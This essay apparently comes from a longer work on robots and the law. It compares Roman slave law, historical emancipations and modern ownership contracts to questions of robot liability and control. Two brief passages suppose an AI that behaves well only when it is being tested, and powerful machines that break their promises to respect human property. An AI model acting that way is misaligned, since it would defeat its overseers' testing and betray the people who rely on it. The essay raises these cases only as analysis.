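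Suppose the care home lets a kitchen robot order food and gives it a budget of €1,000. A capped fund would work the same way whether or not the robot wanted anything. The grocer would know the most it could recover, and the home would know the most it could lose. Katz's trust would also correct a weakness in the Roman version, since the home could not empty the fund before the grocer's bill arrived. But Deibel doubts that an AI system would be competent to run the trust, so the trustee would presumably be a person or a bank.

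A register of robots and their permissions would not require the robots to have desires. It would serve the same purpose as the notice outside a Roman slave's shop, without the risk of rain making it illegible. The European Parliament suggested a robot register in 2017. Ulpian's rule about masters who kept changing their slaves' permissions would also be useful, because a robot's maker can change its permissions overnight with a software update. Under a similar rule, a grocer who had relied on the old permissions would not bear the loss.

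However, the Romans would probably not have capped the care home's liability. The home has appointed the robot to buy its food, as a master appointed a manager, so if the robot ordered €1,500 of groceries, the home would owe €1,500. The cap protected masters whose slaves traded on their own account, and a robot that wants nothing cannot meaningfully do that. The rule for ships also favours full liability, since somebody who meets a delivery robot on the pavement has even less chance to investigate its owner than a merchant on the quay had to investigate a captain's. Roman law therefore mostly supports full liability, and anyone who wants to limit what robot owners owe needs a modern reason, such as encouraging people to try new machines.

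The home could avoid surprises by approving every order in advance, similar to the Roman legal action for deals that a master had ordered. Deibel thinks this would be legally simple but inefficient, because it would keep AI systems inside what Katz called a "walled garden" and make it hard for new firms to enter the market. For a kitchen robot, having a manager sign large orders might still be worthwhile.

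Noxal surrender would work less well with robots than it did with slaves. A Roman victim received somebody who could work for him or whom he could sell. A resident with a broken hip has little use for the robot that broke it, and its resale value may have collapsed because of the injury. Deibel compares noxal liability to compulsory insurance, with a ceiling that would probably depend on the robot's market value or the financial benefits of the technology. Insurance would certainly be more useful to the resident than the robot. But a ceiling at the robot's price would often be too low, because a cheap robot can injure somebody as badly as an expensive one. Victims would face a similar shortfall if a company were set up to own one robot and almost nothing else.

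The Roman incentives work only on an agent that wants something, so the chance to buy its freedom would not make a robot without desires keep better accounts. Engineers train some AI models with numerical "rewards", but these are signals for adjusting the software, and the robot does not save them up to spend later. A robot's owner still has the master's information problem, and Deibel points out that even designers cannot always predict what an AI system will do. But an owner can log a robot's actions, test it on invented orders and replace its software, all without offering it anything. None of these methods is foolproof. A capable robot that did have aims of its own might learn to behave well only during tests, and the Roman incentives would then be relevant.

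The analogy with slaves is unnecessary if robots want nothing, because lawyers can design its useful parts (a budget, a register and a rule that owners pay) without mentioning slaves. If robots do want things, the incentives that worked for Stichus may work for them too, but owning them may also be wrong for the same reasons that it was wrong to own him.

### Bryson's case for servants people own

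The computer scientist Joanna Bryson defended the comparison on different grounds. In *Robots Should Be Slaves* (2010), she explained that by "slaves" she meant "servants you own", not people you own. She thinks servants are useful as long as nobody is dehumanised, that a robot can serve without being a person, that people may rightly own robots, and that it would be wrong to let them believe their robots are persons. Her conclusion is close to current law.

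Her argument starts from the fact that people design robots and choose their goals, either directly or by choosing how they learn. A robot therefore cannot mind being thwarted unless somebody has built it to mind. She concludes that builders have a duty to make robots to which their owners have no obligations. A robot's memory should be continuously backed up elsewhere, and its body should be easy to replace, so that nobody would hesitate to save a human instead of a robot from a burning building.

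Bryson also thinks that treating robots as persons harms people. People who socialise with machines may spend less time with friends, although she accepts that attachment to a robot could sometimes do good, as dogs do for isolated old people. She also worries that organisations will blame their machines. Her example is an unstaffed railway station early on a Sunday morning, where a train fails to stop and nobody is there to apologise or find a taxi for a passenger with a flight to catch. The rail company saves a wage and also escapes the responsibility that came with having a person on the platform. A care home that replaced its night staff with robots might escape responsibility similarly.

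Bryson's point about responsibility is her strongest, and it holds even if she is wrong about what robots might feel. Her claim that people determine a robot's goals is less reliable. She allowed for robots that learn, but a builder who chooses how a system learns has much less control over the result than one who chooses each goal. A duty to build robots that cannot suffer is also hard to follow if, as Carlsmith argues, almost nobody knows how to tell which systems deserve moral concern. Builders could still reduce the risk by leaving out anything that might plausibly amount to suffering, which is roughly what Bryson wants.

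Bryson also writes that robots' goals come from "us". In the care home, the goals come mostly from the maker, while the manager pays for the robots and the residents live with them. She recommends giving owners access to a robot's programming, which would help the manager but not the residents. Even if she is right about the legal imbalance between people and robots, her argument may do little about the power some people gain by owning them.

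### Whether anyone should use the comparison

In *Both/And*, Gunkel (2023) calls proposals of this kind "Slavery 2.0". Roman slaves had a position between persons and things, and some writers hope that a similar position for robots would spare the law from having to choose between the two. Gunkel argues that it would create more and worse problems than it solved. This criticism seems most damaging to schemes that would give a robot some of the legal powers of a person while leaving it wholly under its owner's control. Bryson can reply that her robot servants are simply things, as a dishwasher is. But her reply depends on the builders having done their duty. If a robot did mind how people treated it, her rules would leave it, much like a slave, with no protection.

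Another objection is that the comparison demeans people who were enslaved. Chesterman warns that equating AI with oppressed humans risks trivialising the achievement of human rights. Bryson partly defended the word "slave" by noting that racism became attached to slavery through the African slave trade, and that earlier slaves often came from their masters' own people. This is true, but it is a weak defence because Roman slavery was also brutal.

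The Digest supports the objection. In Scott's translation, Ulpian says that a master may not deduct the loss from the fund when a slave has wounded himself, any more than if the slave had killed himself or jumped off a precipice. Nothing in the robot proposals corresponds to the person in that passage. Writers who borrow the accounting but leave out the slave describe slavery as the owners saw it. Deibel says plainly that slavery was immoral and that studying its law is no defence of it, but a reader could still be left thinking of slavery as a clever piece of commercial law.

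Chesterman also objects, more practically, that legislators can already create entities with limited funds, and that long-discarded slave law is not the best argument for doing so. They don't need slave law for the most useful Roman rules either. Ulpian held that it made no difference whether a shop manager was free or a slave, and he applied the same rule to ships' captains. Legislators could use the law on free managers as a model for requiring a public notice of what a robot may do and making its owner pay in full when it does its job badly.

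## How unequal legal statuses have ended: seizure, purchase, concession and self-interest

Roman masters freed many slaves individually, but slavery survived because masters could always buy more. Whole groups have escaped an inferior legal status in other ways. Some took power by force. In other cases, a government paid the stronger side to give up its rights over the weaker. Ruling groups have also conceded rights out of fear or because they expected to gain from it.

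### Slave soldiers who took power

Medieval rulers in the Middle East often trusted slave soldiers more than free ones, because a free commander had relatives, land and a home district that he might turn against his ruler. The sultans of Egypt bought boys on the steppe north of the Black Sea, converted them to Islam, trained them as cavalry and usually freed them when their training ended. These soldiers were known as Mamluks, from the Arabic for "owned". They had no relatives or land in Egypt and owed their careers and pay to a single master, which was supposed to keep them loyal.

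This safeguard failed when the master died. Sultan al-Salih Ayyub, who had built up a large Mamluk regiment, died in November 1249, while a French crusading army was invading Egypt. His Mamluks helped defeat the crusaders. But his son Turanshah began giving the best posts to his own followers, and in May 1250 the Mamluks killed him. They were the best troops in the country, and living apart from Egyptian society had made them loyal to one another. Mamluk sultans then ruled Egypt until the Ottomans conquered it in 1517.

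The Mamluks took power but did not abolish slavery. They kept buying slave boys as recruits and largely excluded their own sons from the Mamluk regiments. The old ruling family lost its throne, and the peasants still paid taxes to support an army.

Ottoman sultans used stricter safeguards with the Janissaries, an infantry corps founded in the fourteenth century. Officials took boys from Christian families, mostly in the Balkans, and raised them as Muslims and slaves of the sultan. For a long time Janissaries could not marry or practise a trade, so they had no sons to promote and no income except the sultan's pay. They disliked these rules and were strong enough to get rid of them. By the late sixteenth century many had married and were enrolling their sons in the corps, and others kept shops. By the eighteenth century the levy of boys had practically ended, and the corps had become a privileged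 body of armed men whose slave status was little more than nominal.

In 1622 the Janissaries deposed and killed Osman II, whom they suspected of planning to replace them. In 1807 they helped depose Selim III, who had been building a new European-style army. Mahmud II prepared for much longer than either sultan, winning over the artillery, the clergy and many townspeople. When the Janissaries mutinied in June 1826, his gunners shelled their barracks and his troops killed thousands of them.

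In Emerson's terms, the sultans depended on the Janissaries because they had no other army, and trying to raise one was dangerous because the Janissaries could anticipate it.

### Saint-Domingue

Planters in the French colony of Saint-Domingue, now Haiti, tried to keep weapons away from the people they enslaved. The royal slave code of 1685 banned slaves from carrying arms or gathering with slaves from other estates. By 1789 the colony had roughly half a million enslaved people, at least seven for every free person. The planters' safety depended on free people acting together, and the French Revolution divided them. Royalists opposed revolutionaries, and white colonists fought free people of colour over whether to grant them political rights.

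Enslaved people in the north rose in August 1791 and burned hundreds of plantations. When France went to war with Spain and Britain in 1793, each side needed soldiers. The ban on arming slaves collapsed because the masters' enemies now had reason to break it. Spain armed the rebels, and French officials tried to win them back by offering freedom, first to those who would fight and then to everyone enslaved in the north. The government in Paris abolished slavery throughout the French colonies in 1794.

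Napoleon sent an army in 1802 to regain control. News that France was restoring slavery in Guadeloupe turned many of his local allies against him, and yellow fever killed much of his army. Haiti declared independence in January 1804. Haiti's was the only slave revolt to end slavery across a whole country, which is a reason for caution about seizure as a route to freedom. Most revolts failed, and the authorities usually killed the rebels.

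The former slaves had won power in Haiti, but they still lacked formal recognition abroad. In 1825 France sent warships and demanded 150 million francs in return for recognising the country, mainly to compensate the planters who had enslaved Haitians. It later reduced the total to 90 million. Haitians had to pay this even though they had already suffered most of the losses in the war.

### Paying the owners

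Britain's Slavery Abolition Act of 1833 freed about 800,000 people, most of them in the Caribbean, and compensated their owners with £20 million of taxpayers' money. This was about £25 for each enslaved person, and roughly 40% of what the government spent in a year. The enslaved received nothing, and had to provide part of the owners' compensation through their labour. From August 1834, everyone aged six or over had to keep working for their former owner as an "apprentice", mostly without pay. The apprenticeships were supposed to last up to six years, but protests helped to end them in 1838.

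Parliament could end slavery because it controlled the navy and the budget. But planters and their creditors had influence in Parliament, although the 1832 Reform Act had recently weakened it. Enslaved people had no vote, but they could make slavery expensive to maintain. Around Christmas 1831, tens of thousands of them in Jamaica stopped work, and many rebelled. The colonial authorities crushed the revolt and executed hundreds, which added to public anger in Britain.

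Some abolitionists objected that compensation treated people as rightful property. Defenders of compensation thought the owners would otherwise block or delay the law, and they were probably right. Every year of delay would have meant another year of slavery. That explains why Parliament paid the owners, but not why it paid the enslaved nothing, except that they had no votes and could not block the law.

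### Why a ruling elite gave away the vote

A poor majority that can vote will probably tax the rich, so it is puzzling that rich rulers ever extended the vote. Acemoglu and Robinson's *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000) explains this with a commitment problem, in which a promise fails because the person making it will later gain by breaking it and nobody will be able to stop them. Rich rulers facing a revolution can promise to share their income for ever, but they have no reason to keep paying once the threat has passed.

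Suppose that 80% of a country's people are poor and earn £50 a year, while the rich earn £300, which makes the average £100. The rich set the taxes, and the state divides the revenue equally among everyone. No government can tax income at more than 40%, because above that rate people would shift their work out of the tax collector's reach. In most years the poor are too disorganised to threaten anyone, but occasionally, perhaps after a lost war, they could revolt successfully. A revolution would destroy just over half the country's wealth and leave the rich with nothing, and the poor would share what remained, which would give each of them £60 a year.

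In a quiet year the rich set no tax, and the poor earn £50. In a year of unrest the rich can offer the full 40% tax, which would raise a poor person's income to £70. That is more than a revolution would bring, but the poor know that the payments will stop when the unrest does. Let q be the chance of unrest in any year, and suppose that people value £1 next year at 90p now. Expressed as a steady yearly income, the offer is worth:

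value of temporary payments = 70 − 0.9 × (1 − q) × 20

The 20 is the income a poor person loses in each quiet year, when it falls from £70 back to £50. If the rich extend the vote instead, the poor majority can set the 40% tax every year, whether or not there is unrest.

| What the poor get | Unrest in 1 year in 20 | Unrest in 3 years in 5 |
|---|---|---|
| No payments | £50 | £50 |
| Payments only during unrest | £53 | £63 |
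| Revolution | £60 | £60 |
| The vote | £70 | £70 |

When unrest is rare, the poor would choose a revolution over temporary payments, so the rich have to give them the vote. A rich person then has £220 a year after tax and transfers, but would lose everything in a revolution. When unrest is frequent, the rich can keep power, because the poor can expect to be able to threaten a revolution again soon, which makes the payments more credible.

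A well-organised working class may therefore be less likely to win the vote. Acemoglu and Robinson think this fits nineteenth-century Germany, which had the largest socialist party in Europe. Germany's rulers introduced a welfare state but kept real power away from parliament until 1919. Britain and France had weaker labour movements but extended voting rights earlier.

In *Why did the West Extend the Franchise? A Correction* (2018), Acemoglu and Robinson corrected their result, which *Democratization as a Continuous Choice* (2020) identifies as the original paper's first proposition. In the example, if unrest came in one year in five, the rich would be tempted to delay extending the vote, whereas under the simple version they would seem to have to extend it at once. Temporary payments alone would be worth only about £56 to the poor, too little to prevent a revolt. But if the poor were sure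 of getting the vote at the next unrest, taking payments now and waiting would be worth about £65, and they would rather wait than revolt. The original reasoning still works when unrest is as rare as one year in twenty, because the next chance to win the vote is then too far away.

The model also assumes that rulers cannot take the vote back. In 1850, French politicians took it from 2.8 million men, two years after introducing universal male suffrage. Acemoglu and Robinson accept that coups happen but argue that excluding people becomes harder once they have formed parties. The model also omits rulers' option of using force instead of making concessions. In *Automation and Repression*, Acemoglu, Gitmez and Shadmehr (2026) find that automation can make force more attractive.

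In Britain, the rich paid more after more people gained the vote. Taxes rose from about 8% of national product in 1867 to nearly 19% in 1927, and the tax system became more progressive. The 1927 figure follows a world war, so redistribution cannot explain all of the increase. The rise in the share of ten-year-olds in school, from 40% in 1870 to 100% in 1900, is better evidence that poorer families benefited.

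The elite may instead have come to believe in equality, or politicians may have hoped that new voters would reward them. Acemoglu and Robinson reply that Enlightenment ideas had spread across Europe long before Sweden and Germany democratised. They also point out that Benjamin Disraeli's Conservatives lost the election that followed their own 1867 reform. The party may still have hoped to win, but most of the voters added by the reform were in towns, where the Conservatives were weak. Acemoglu and Robinson do think changing values explain why British women won the vote, because the suffragettes' campaign posed no serious threat of revolution and letting women vote did little to redistribute income from rich to poor.

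### Riots and votes in 1831

Earl Grey, the prime minister who introduced Britain's first major electoral reform in 1831, told Parliament, "I am reforming to preserve, not to overthrow." Politicians who want a bill passed have reason to exaggerate a danger, so Aidt and Franck (2015), in *Democratization Under the Threat of Revolution*, looked for evidence in how people voted.

Between August 1830 and the spring of 1831, landless farm labourers in England burned haystacks, demanded money and smashed the threshing machines that were taking their winter work. These were the Swing riots, named after the mythical Captain Swing, whose signature appeared on threatening letters. In March 1831 the reform bill passed a vote in the House of Commons by 302 to 301. Grey then called an election that became in effect a referendum on reform. At most 3% of the English population could vote, many of them in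 small market towns surrounded by farmland.

Aidt and Franck mapped 2,818 riots and counted how many occurred within 10 kilometres of each of the 244 English constituencies. They compared these counts with the share of seats won by the Whigs and Radicals, who supported reform, controlling for earlier elections and local conditions. Each additional riot nearby was associated with a rise of 0.47 percentage points in the reformers' share. The reformers' average share rose from 42.9% in 1830 to 56.6% in 1831, and Aidt and Franck estimate that the riots alone would have raised it to 48.1%. They call this about half of the increase, but it is closer to two fifths.

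Aidt and Franck tested whether riots were simply more common in places already turning towards reform. They found that the later riots did not predict the results of the 1830 election, which was held before the riots reached their peak. Riots 50 to 75 kilometres away had no clear effect on the vote, which suggests that voters reacted to what they saw locally. The riots had spread along the roads from Sevenoaks in Kent, so they also used each constituency's travel time from Sevenoaks to isolate differences in rioting that probably had nothing to do with local politics. This method produced larger estimates, but it would mislead if travel time from Sevenoaks affected the vote in some other way. Together, the tests are strong evidence that the riots changed votes, though the size of the effect is less certain.

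Members of Parliament may have had different motives from the voters. *What Motivates an Oligarchic Elite to Democratize?* (2019), which Franck co-wrote, finds that peaceful campaigning, mass support for reform and, for some members, political advantage influenced the March 1831 vote in the Commons. Violence in towns had some influence, but violence in the countryside did not. This is compatible with the earlier results, because a shopkeeper who could see burning haystacks may have been more frightened than a politician in London, but it shows that fear was only one of several reasons for reform. *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation*, by Aidt, Leon and colleagues, reports that credible threats of revolution also led to reform elsewhere in Europe and in Africa.

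The 1832 Act fits Acemoglu and Robinson's model awkwardly, because the labourers who rioted did not get the vote. The Act enfranchised more owners and tenants of valuable property, but the English electorate grew only to between 4% and 6% of the population. In the model, giving the vote to so few people would not solve the commitment problem, because the poor still could not set taxes. The riots did frighten voters into supporting reform, and the reform may have worked by separating the middle classes from the poor, who would then have had fewer allies in a revolution. The reform of 1867 fits the model better, because working-class voters became the majority in every urban constituency.

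### Why husbands gave up their wives' property

English and American wives gained important rights without threatening a revolution. Under coverture, a rule of English common law that the American states inherited, a woman's legal identity merged with her husband's at marriage. According to Chesterman, the jurist William Blackstone held that husband and wife were one person, and that person was the husband. A single woman could own land and make contracts, but a wife's property passed to her husband or into his control, and she had no right to her own earnings or to custody of her children.

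Legislators removed these restrictions gradually. Iowa allowed mothers custody in 1838, and England did so for children under seven a year later. Maine let wives own separate property in 1844. England followed with property acts in 1870, 1874 and 1882. By 1900 husbands and wives had nearly equal rights in these areas, but women in Britain could not vote in national elections until 1918, and the United States did not guarantee them the vote nationally until 1920. The legislators who gave wives these rights were all men, elected only by men.

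Doepke and Tertilt (2009), in *Women's Liberation*, explain this by separating a man's interests as a husband from his interests as a father. As a husband, he preferred his own wife to have no rights. But a father who left his daughter £1,000 was in effect leaving it to her husband, who could gamble it away. Rich families could protect a daughter's money with a trust, but most families could not. A father also wanted his children to marry well-educated people, and how well other men's children were educated depended partly on how much say their mothers had in their schooling. He could not vote for rights for every wife except his own, so he had to weigh these gains against his loss as a husband.

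In Doepke and Tertilt's model, couples choose how many children to have and how much to educate them, and men vote on whether wives should share in family decisions. Mothers care more about their children's well-being than fathers do, so giving wives more power leads to more schooling. When education brings little benefit, men do better by keeping all the power. As technology makes education more valuable, men eventually gain more as fathers from sharing power than they lose as husbands, and they then vote for women's rights.

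Some evidence supports this explanation. The American states that first gave wives property and earnings rights were wealthier and more urban, with more schooling for girls, and states with lower birth rates tended to give wives more rights. Doepke and Tertilt found that debates in newspapers and Parliament shifted from the rights of husbands to the needs of children. But men may not have been stating their real motives, and urban states could have changed their laws for other reasons, such as stronger campaigns by women. The model also depends heavily on the assumption that mothers care more about their children than fathers do.

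Some evidence counts against the rival theory that men wanted their wives to earn wages. Only 5% of married American women were in the labour force as late as 1920, and one study that Doepke and Tertilt cited found that more women worked in the states without the new laws. Campaigners such as Caroline Norton in England and Elizabeth Cady Stanton in the United States deserve more credit than they get in the model, because legislators had to hear about the injustice before they would vote to end it. Self-interest may help explain why men eventually listened.

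Husbands lost control of money and children, but men kept some of their advantages. Many American employers refused to hire married women as teachers or clerks until the Second World War, decades after wives had won the right to keep what they earned.

### When scarce workers gain freedom

A shortage of workers can also change owners' interests, but it may lead to less freedom. The economist Evsey Domar argued in *The Causes of Slavery or Serfdom* (1970) that free land, free peasants and a class of landowners who do no farm work cannot all coexist. If a peasant can farm empty land, he won't pay rent or work for a landlord who offers him less than he could earn alone. Landlords can then live off their estates only if the government stops the peasants from leaving. Domar's main example was Russia, where conquest opened new land in the sixteenth century and the law code of 1649 bound peasants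 to their lords permanently.

The opposite happened in England. The Black Death killed at least a third of its people in the fourteenth century, and serfdom declined over the following generations, even though Parliament tried to hold down wages and stop workers from moving. Domar recognised that scarcity alone could not explain both outcomes and that politics mattered too.

In *The Economics of Labor Coercion* (2011), Daron Acemoglu and Alexander Wolitzky offer a way to explain why scarce labour could weaken serfdom in England but strengthen it in much of eastern Europe. In their model, an employer can spend money on force, such as guards, to make a worker's alternatives worse. Scarce labour raises the price of goods, so each worker's effort is worth more and employers have more reason to use force. But scarcity also improves workers' chances elsewhere, which makes it more expensive to get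 them to work hard, so employers settle for less effort and gain less from force. The result depends on which effect is stronger. An English serf who ran away might find work in a town or with another lord who was short of labour. Landlords in much of eastern Europe could sell grain abroad, and their peasants had fewer towns to run to. Historians still disagree about how much of the difference this explains, since lords in some regions were also better organised than their peasants.

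### Whether these cases apply to robots

People who suffered under these laws had interests that their legal status denied. An enslaved man might want to leave the plantation, and a separated mother might want to see her children. Nobody knows whether any robot has comparable interests. Chesterman calls the analogy between emancipation and legal recognition for machines "powerful but perilous", partly because it can hide this difference. Enslaved people and wives were always natural persons, and Alexander, Simon and Pinard argue in *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) that the law recognises such persons but does not create them. A robot without interests could be a legal person only as a company is, and making it one would not end an injustice.

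Most of these routes also worked because the weaker side wanted something. Rebels in Saint-Domingue wanted freedom enough to risk death, and the poor in the franchise model accept the vote because it makes them better off. A robot without desires would not revolt for its own sake, though it might still do great damage by following a badly chosen goal. Owners could be paid whether or not the robots wanted anything, but legislators would have little reason to buy the robots' freedom if nobody benefited.

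If robots do have interests, people's self-interest may protect robots less well than it protected wives. A man who voted for married women's property rights might have had a daughter who would benefit, but voters have no such family tie to robots. They would have to gain in some other way, such as by being able to trade with robots more easily. Scarcity might not help robots either. A shortage would make each robot more valuable, but one that depends on its maker for software updates would still have poor alternatives to staying, so its position would be closer to that of a Russian peasant than an English serf.

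The safeguards that failed against slave soldiers are relevant even if robots feel nothing. The sultans kept their troops apart from society, but this also helped the troops act together. Robots that run the same software might fail or misbehave together without conspiring. A government that relied on one maker's robots for its defence would also find them hard to replace, as the sultans did with the Janissaries.

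People may be the weaker side in some of these comparisons. Farm labourers in 1830 were already losing work to machines that other people owned. In the care home, the maker of the robots might promise permanently low prices if the manager dismisses her night staff. She would then be in the position of the poor in the franchise model, because the maker would gain by breaking its promise once she had no alternative. A contract that fixed the price would help if a court would enforce it, and so would a share in control of the software. She should insist on these terms before she dismisses her staff, because afterwards the maker will have little reason to agree.

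People would face a worse version of the same problem with machines that were too powerful to resist. Such machines could promise to respect human property and later break that promise. The vote worked as a commitment because it gave the poor some lasting power over taxes, and rulers could not easily take it back. A legal right would protect people much less against machines that could ignore the courts.

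## Owning a robot and controlling it are different things

The care home's manager could try to escape the maker's power by buying her dozen robots outright, but the maker could still change overnight how they behave. "Ownership" covers several claims that different people can hold at the same time.

### Four claims on one robot

Title to a robot is legal ownership, which normally includes the right to sell it and to recover it from anyone who takes it. A second right is to the income the robot earns. A third is the right to direct it, which means deciding what it does within the limits of contract and law. The fourth kind of power is the technical ability to update the robot's software, disable it or operate it remotely, with or without permission. The first three are legal rights, or formal power, while technical ability is actual power.

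| Claim | If the home leases the robots | If the home buys them |
|---|---|---|
| Title | Leasing company owns the machines, maker owns the software | Home owns the machines, maker owns the software |
| Income | Leasing company gets rent, maker gets software fees, home keeps the rest | Maker gets software fees, home keeps the rest |
| Right to direct | Manager, within the lease and the software licence | Manager, within the software licence |
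| Technical ability | Mostly the maker | Mostly the maker |

Buying the robots changes the first two rows a lot but doesn't change the last. The manager has some technical ability because she can press the off switch, but she can't start a robot that the maker has blocked. The residents hold none of the four claims.

### Who decides what the contract leaves open

A lease can fix the rent and list the robots' tasks, but its drafters can't foresee every flu outbreak or software update. In *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* (1986), the economists Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart defined the owner of an asset as whoever decides how to use it in cases the contract leaves open. They called this power residual control rights. It matters most when one side has to spend money before the two sides know what they will disagree about.

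Suppose the home can spend 60 on wider doors, charging points and staff training, and this would let the robots produce 100 of extra value, for a net gain of 40. Once the home has spent the money, the maker can withhold the software until the home agrees to a new price. The investment is worthless without the software and the 60 can't be recovered, so the two sides bargain over the whole 100. If they split it equally, the home gets 50 and loses 10 overall. A manager who expects this won't spend the 60. If the home controlled the software, it would keep the whole 100 and gain 40, so it would invest.

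Economists call this problem hold-up. It hurts the maker too, because the maker would have earned something if it could have committed to asking for only 20. Paying the home 20 in advance would not help by itself, because the home could keep the 20 and still refuse to spend 60 to get back 50. The maker would have to pay the builders directly. That works for doors, which are easy to count, but less well for the months staff spend learning to work alongside a robot.

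Giving the home control can discourage the maker from investing. Suppose the maker could spend 30 on better care software worth 50. If it controls the software, it can sell the improvement to other homes and keep the 50. If it has to bargain with this home, it may get only 25 and decide not to invest. Home control then produces a gain of 40 and maker control a gain of 20, so the home should have control. With other numbers, the maker should have it. The best economic argument for letting the maker keep control of the software is that it can spread one improvement across thousands of customers.

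Hart and John Moore extended the theory to many people and assets in *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm* (1990). They found that assets which are useless without each other should be under the same control. A robot's body and its software are such assets, but makers commonly sell the body and keep the software. Hart and Moore also explained how controlling assets gives someone power over the people who need them to work. A night assistant who can't do her job without the robots has reason to please whoever can lock her out of them.

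This theory assumes that whoever has the right to decide can also carry out the decision, with a court's help if necessary. That assumption is fairly safe for an oven, but less so for a machine that another firm can reprogram remotely.

### Shareholders and managers

The owners of large companies lost day-to-day control of them long before anyone could update a machine remotely. In *The Modern Corporation and Private Property* (1932), the lawyer Adolf Berle and the economist Gardiner Means studied the 200 largest American companies outside banking. They judged that managers controlled 44% of these companies, which held 58% of the group's wealth, because shares were spread among so many people that no shareholder could direct the business. Managers decided what to build and whom to hire, though shareholders still received dividends.

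A pension fund with shares in a robot maker is in a similar position. It has a claim on income and an occasional vote on the board, but the maker's managers and engineers decide what every robot will do after the next update. Charm Care's shares in its supplier don't give it access to the code either, unless it negotiated access separately. A public scheme that paid citizens robot dividends without votes would give them even less control.

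Berle and Means described the United States around 1930. Later research found that a family or the state controls most large companies in much of the world, and the founders of start-ups often keep enough votes to run them. At a robot maker controlled by its founder or a family, one person may hold a large share of the income and most of the control.

### What customers sign

Boston Dynamics' *Spot Terms and Conditions of Lease* (2023, December 2025 version) gives customers who lease Spot, a four-legged industrial robot, neither title to the robot nor a right to its source code. Only Boston Dynamics or an affiliate it has approved may repair the robot. If the customer defaults, for example by leaving the rent unpaid for thirty days, the company may repossess the robot "with or without legal process". Boston Dynamics warns that Spot is generally unsuitable for homes or for use near people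 who may not appreciate the hazards, so a care home is an unlikely customer, but a lease for a humanoid would divide rights in much the same way.

The customer has weaker remedies. If Boston Dynamics breaks the lease, the customer may cancel and recover any unused prepaid rent. The company generally accepts no liability for lost business, and it limits most other claims to what the customer paid over the previous twelve months. A customer who had spent 60 on fitting out a building would be very unlikely to get it back.

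Buyers have more control, but not full control. Under Boston Dynamics' *Spot Terms and Conditions of Sale*, in both the 2020 and December 2025 versions, the buyer gets title to the machine on delivery but not to the software. The company may disable some or all of the robot's functions if the owner uses it as a weapon, to intimidate anyone, or for an illegal purpose. Most people would want somebody to have that power. But the company may also disable a robot that a university bought at an academic discount and then used for non-academic work, which protects the company's prices rather than anyone's safety.

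Other makers also separate the machine from its software. Standard Bots customers buy the equipment and subscribe to the software. In OhmniLabs' *Terms of Sale*, the word "purchase" means "license" wherever it refers to software. The terms of Bonsai Robotics, which makes farm robots, cover web services for authentication, updates and control, which the company may change from time to time. If a robot can't start without logging in to such a service, the maker's bankruptcy could disable it as completely as a dispute over fees could.

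### The operator in the living room

Neo, a home humanoid that needed a person to steer it at launch, shows how far the four claims can be divided in a private house. *NEO Home Robot* (Jang, Sleeper and Børnich, 2025) lists it at $20,000 or $499 a month, so the full price equals about forty months' subscription. Subscribers commit to at least six months and then extend the plan or return the robot, according to eWeek's *1X NEO Humanoid Robot Offers Home Chore Help*. Under 1X's *Pre-Order Terms* (2025), even people who pay the full price may not resell Neo and may use it only at home, so a care home could not use it.

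When Neo doesn't know how to do a chore, the owner can book a 1X employee to guide it remotely. SMARTmania's *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid*, a Czech report, describes the safeguards. The employee can connect only at a time the owner chooses and after the owner gives permission by voice or phone. Lights on the robot's head change colour while the employee is steering it. 1X promises to blur people in the picture, but this does not hide other private information, such as letters on a table. Owners can also mark rooms the robot may not enter, and sharing data for training is optional.

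These are good safeguards, and they give the owner more control than Spot's lease gives a factory. But they presumably run on software that 1X writes and can change, so the owner's right to refuse the operator depends largely on 1X to enforce it. In a care home, the manager would probably be the one to give the operator access, not the resident whose bedroom the operator could see. Remote operation may also last. According to Xataka's *Bern Bornich, CEO de 1X*, Bernt Børnich, 1X's chief executive, expects robots to become fully autonomous but thinks remote operation will never disappear, partly because people can use it to be present somewhere else.

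### The tractor dispute

American farmers have had a longer dispute with a manufacturer over machines they own. Modern tractors contain computers, and Deere & Company, which makes John Deere tractors, produced the only software that could perform every electronic repair on its tractors. In January 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and several states sued Deere, alleging that it monopolised repairs by giving the full software only to its authorised dealers, and that farmers waited longer and paid more as a result. Lina Khan, then the FTC's chair, argued that software had given companies more power to restrict repairs, as Mondaq's *Right To Repair* reports. Deere called the lawsuit baseless and argued that it could not monopolise repair services because it did not provide them directly, according to CBS News' *John Deere owners will get the right to repair their own equipment*.

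The two sides settled in July 2026, before the allegations were tested at trial, and Deere admitted no wrongdoing. Under the proposed *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (US District Court for the Northern District of Illinois, 2026), Deere would have to offer farmers and independent mechanics repair tools equivalent to those its dealers have, on fair and reasonable terms, for ten years. The tools could reset electronic locks and reinstall the machine's software. Future tools would be included once more than half of Deere's American dealer locations have them. The order becomes legally binding only when the judge signs it, and the FTC still listed the case as pending in late July, but Deere agreed to comply in the meantime.

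Deere also agreed to pay $99 million to settle a separate lawsuit by farmers. The judge has given the settlement preliminary approval and will hold a hearing on its fairness in January 2027, according to Western Ag Network's *John Deere $99 Million Right-to-Repair Settlement Moves Toward Approval* (2026). One farmer who had been a lead plaintiff objects that the compensation is inadequate. Equipment World's *Deere Settles With FTC, 5 States to End Right-to-Repair Lawsuit* reports that a landscaping contractor has also sued over Deere's construction and forestry machines.

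Farmers who had bought their tractors owned them all along, and Deere keeps its intellectual property under the order. Farmers gain some of the technical ability that Deere had reserved for its dealers, so the law can move that ability without changing who owns anything. But the order covers only restoring a tractor to factory specification, and Deere still decides what the factory software does. A similar rule for care homes would let a local mechanic restore a robot that had locked itself after a repair, but would not let the manager reject an update that changed the residents' bedtime.

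### When the maker is abroad

Governments have begun to worry about foreign companies having this ability. In January 2025 the US Department of Commerce adopted a rule against Chinese and Russian software in internet-connected cars. That May, members of a congressional committee on China asked federal agencies to investigate Unitree, after security researchers reported that outsiders could access one of its robot dogs remotely. Later that year Ruter, which runs Oslo's public transport, tested a Chinese electric bus and concluded that its maker could in theory stop it remotely.

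Testing what a maker could do doesn't show that it has done it, and some of these officials also want to protect domestic industry. A domestic maker usually has the same technical ability, but a local court can fine it or order it to turn the machines back on, while a foreign government might order a foreign maker to turn them off. Because Chinese firms make most humanoids, few countries can avoid the problem by buying from domestic makers.

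### Which claim gives power over people

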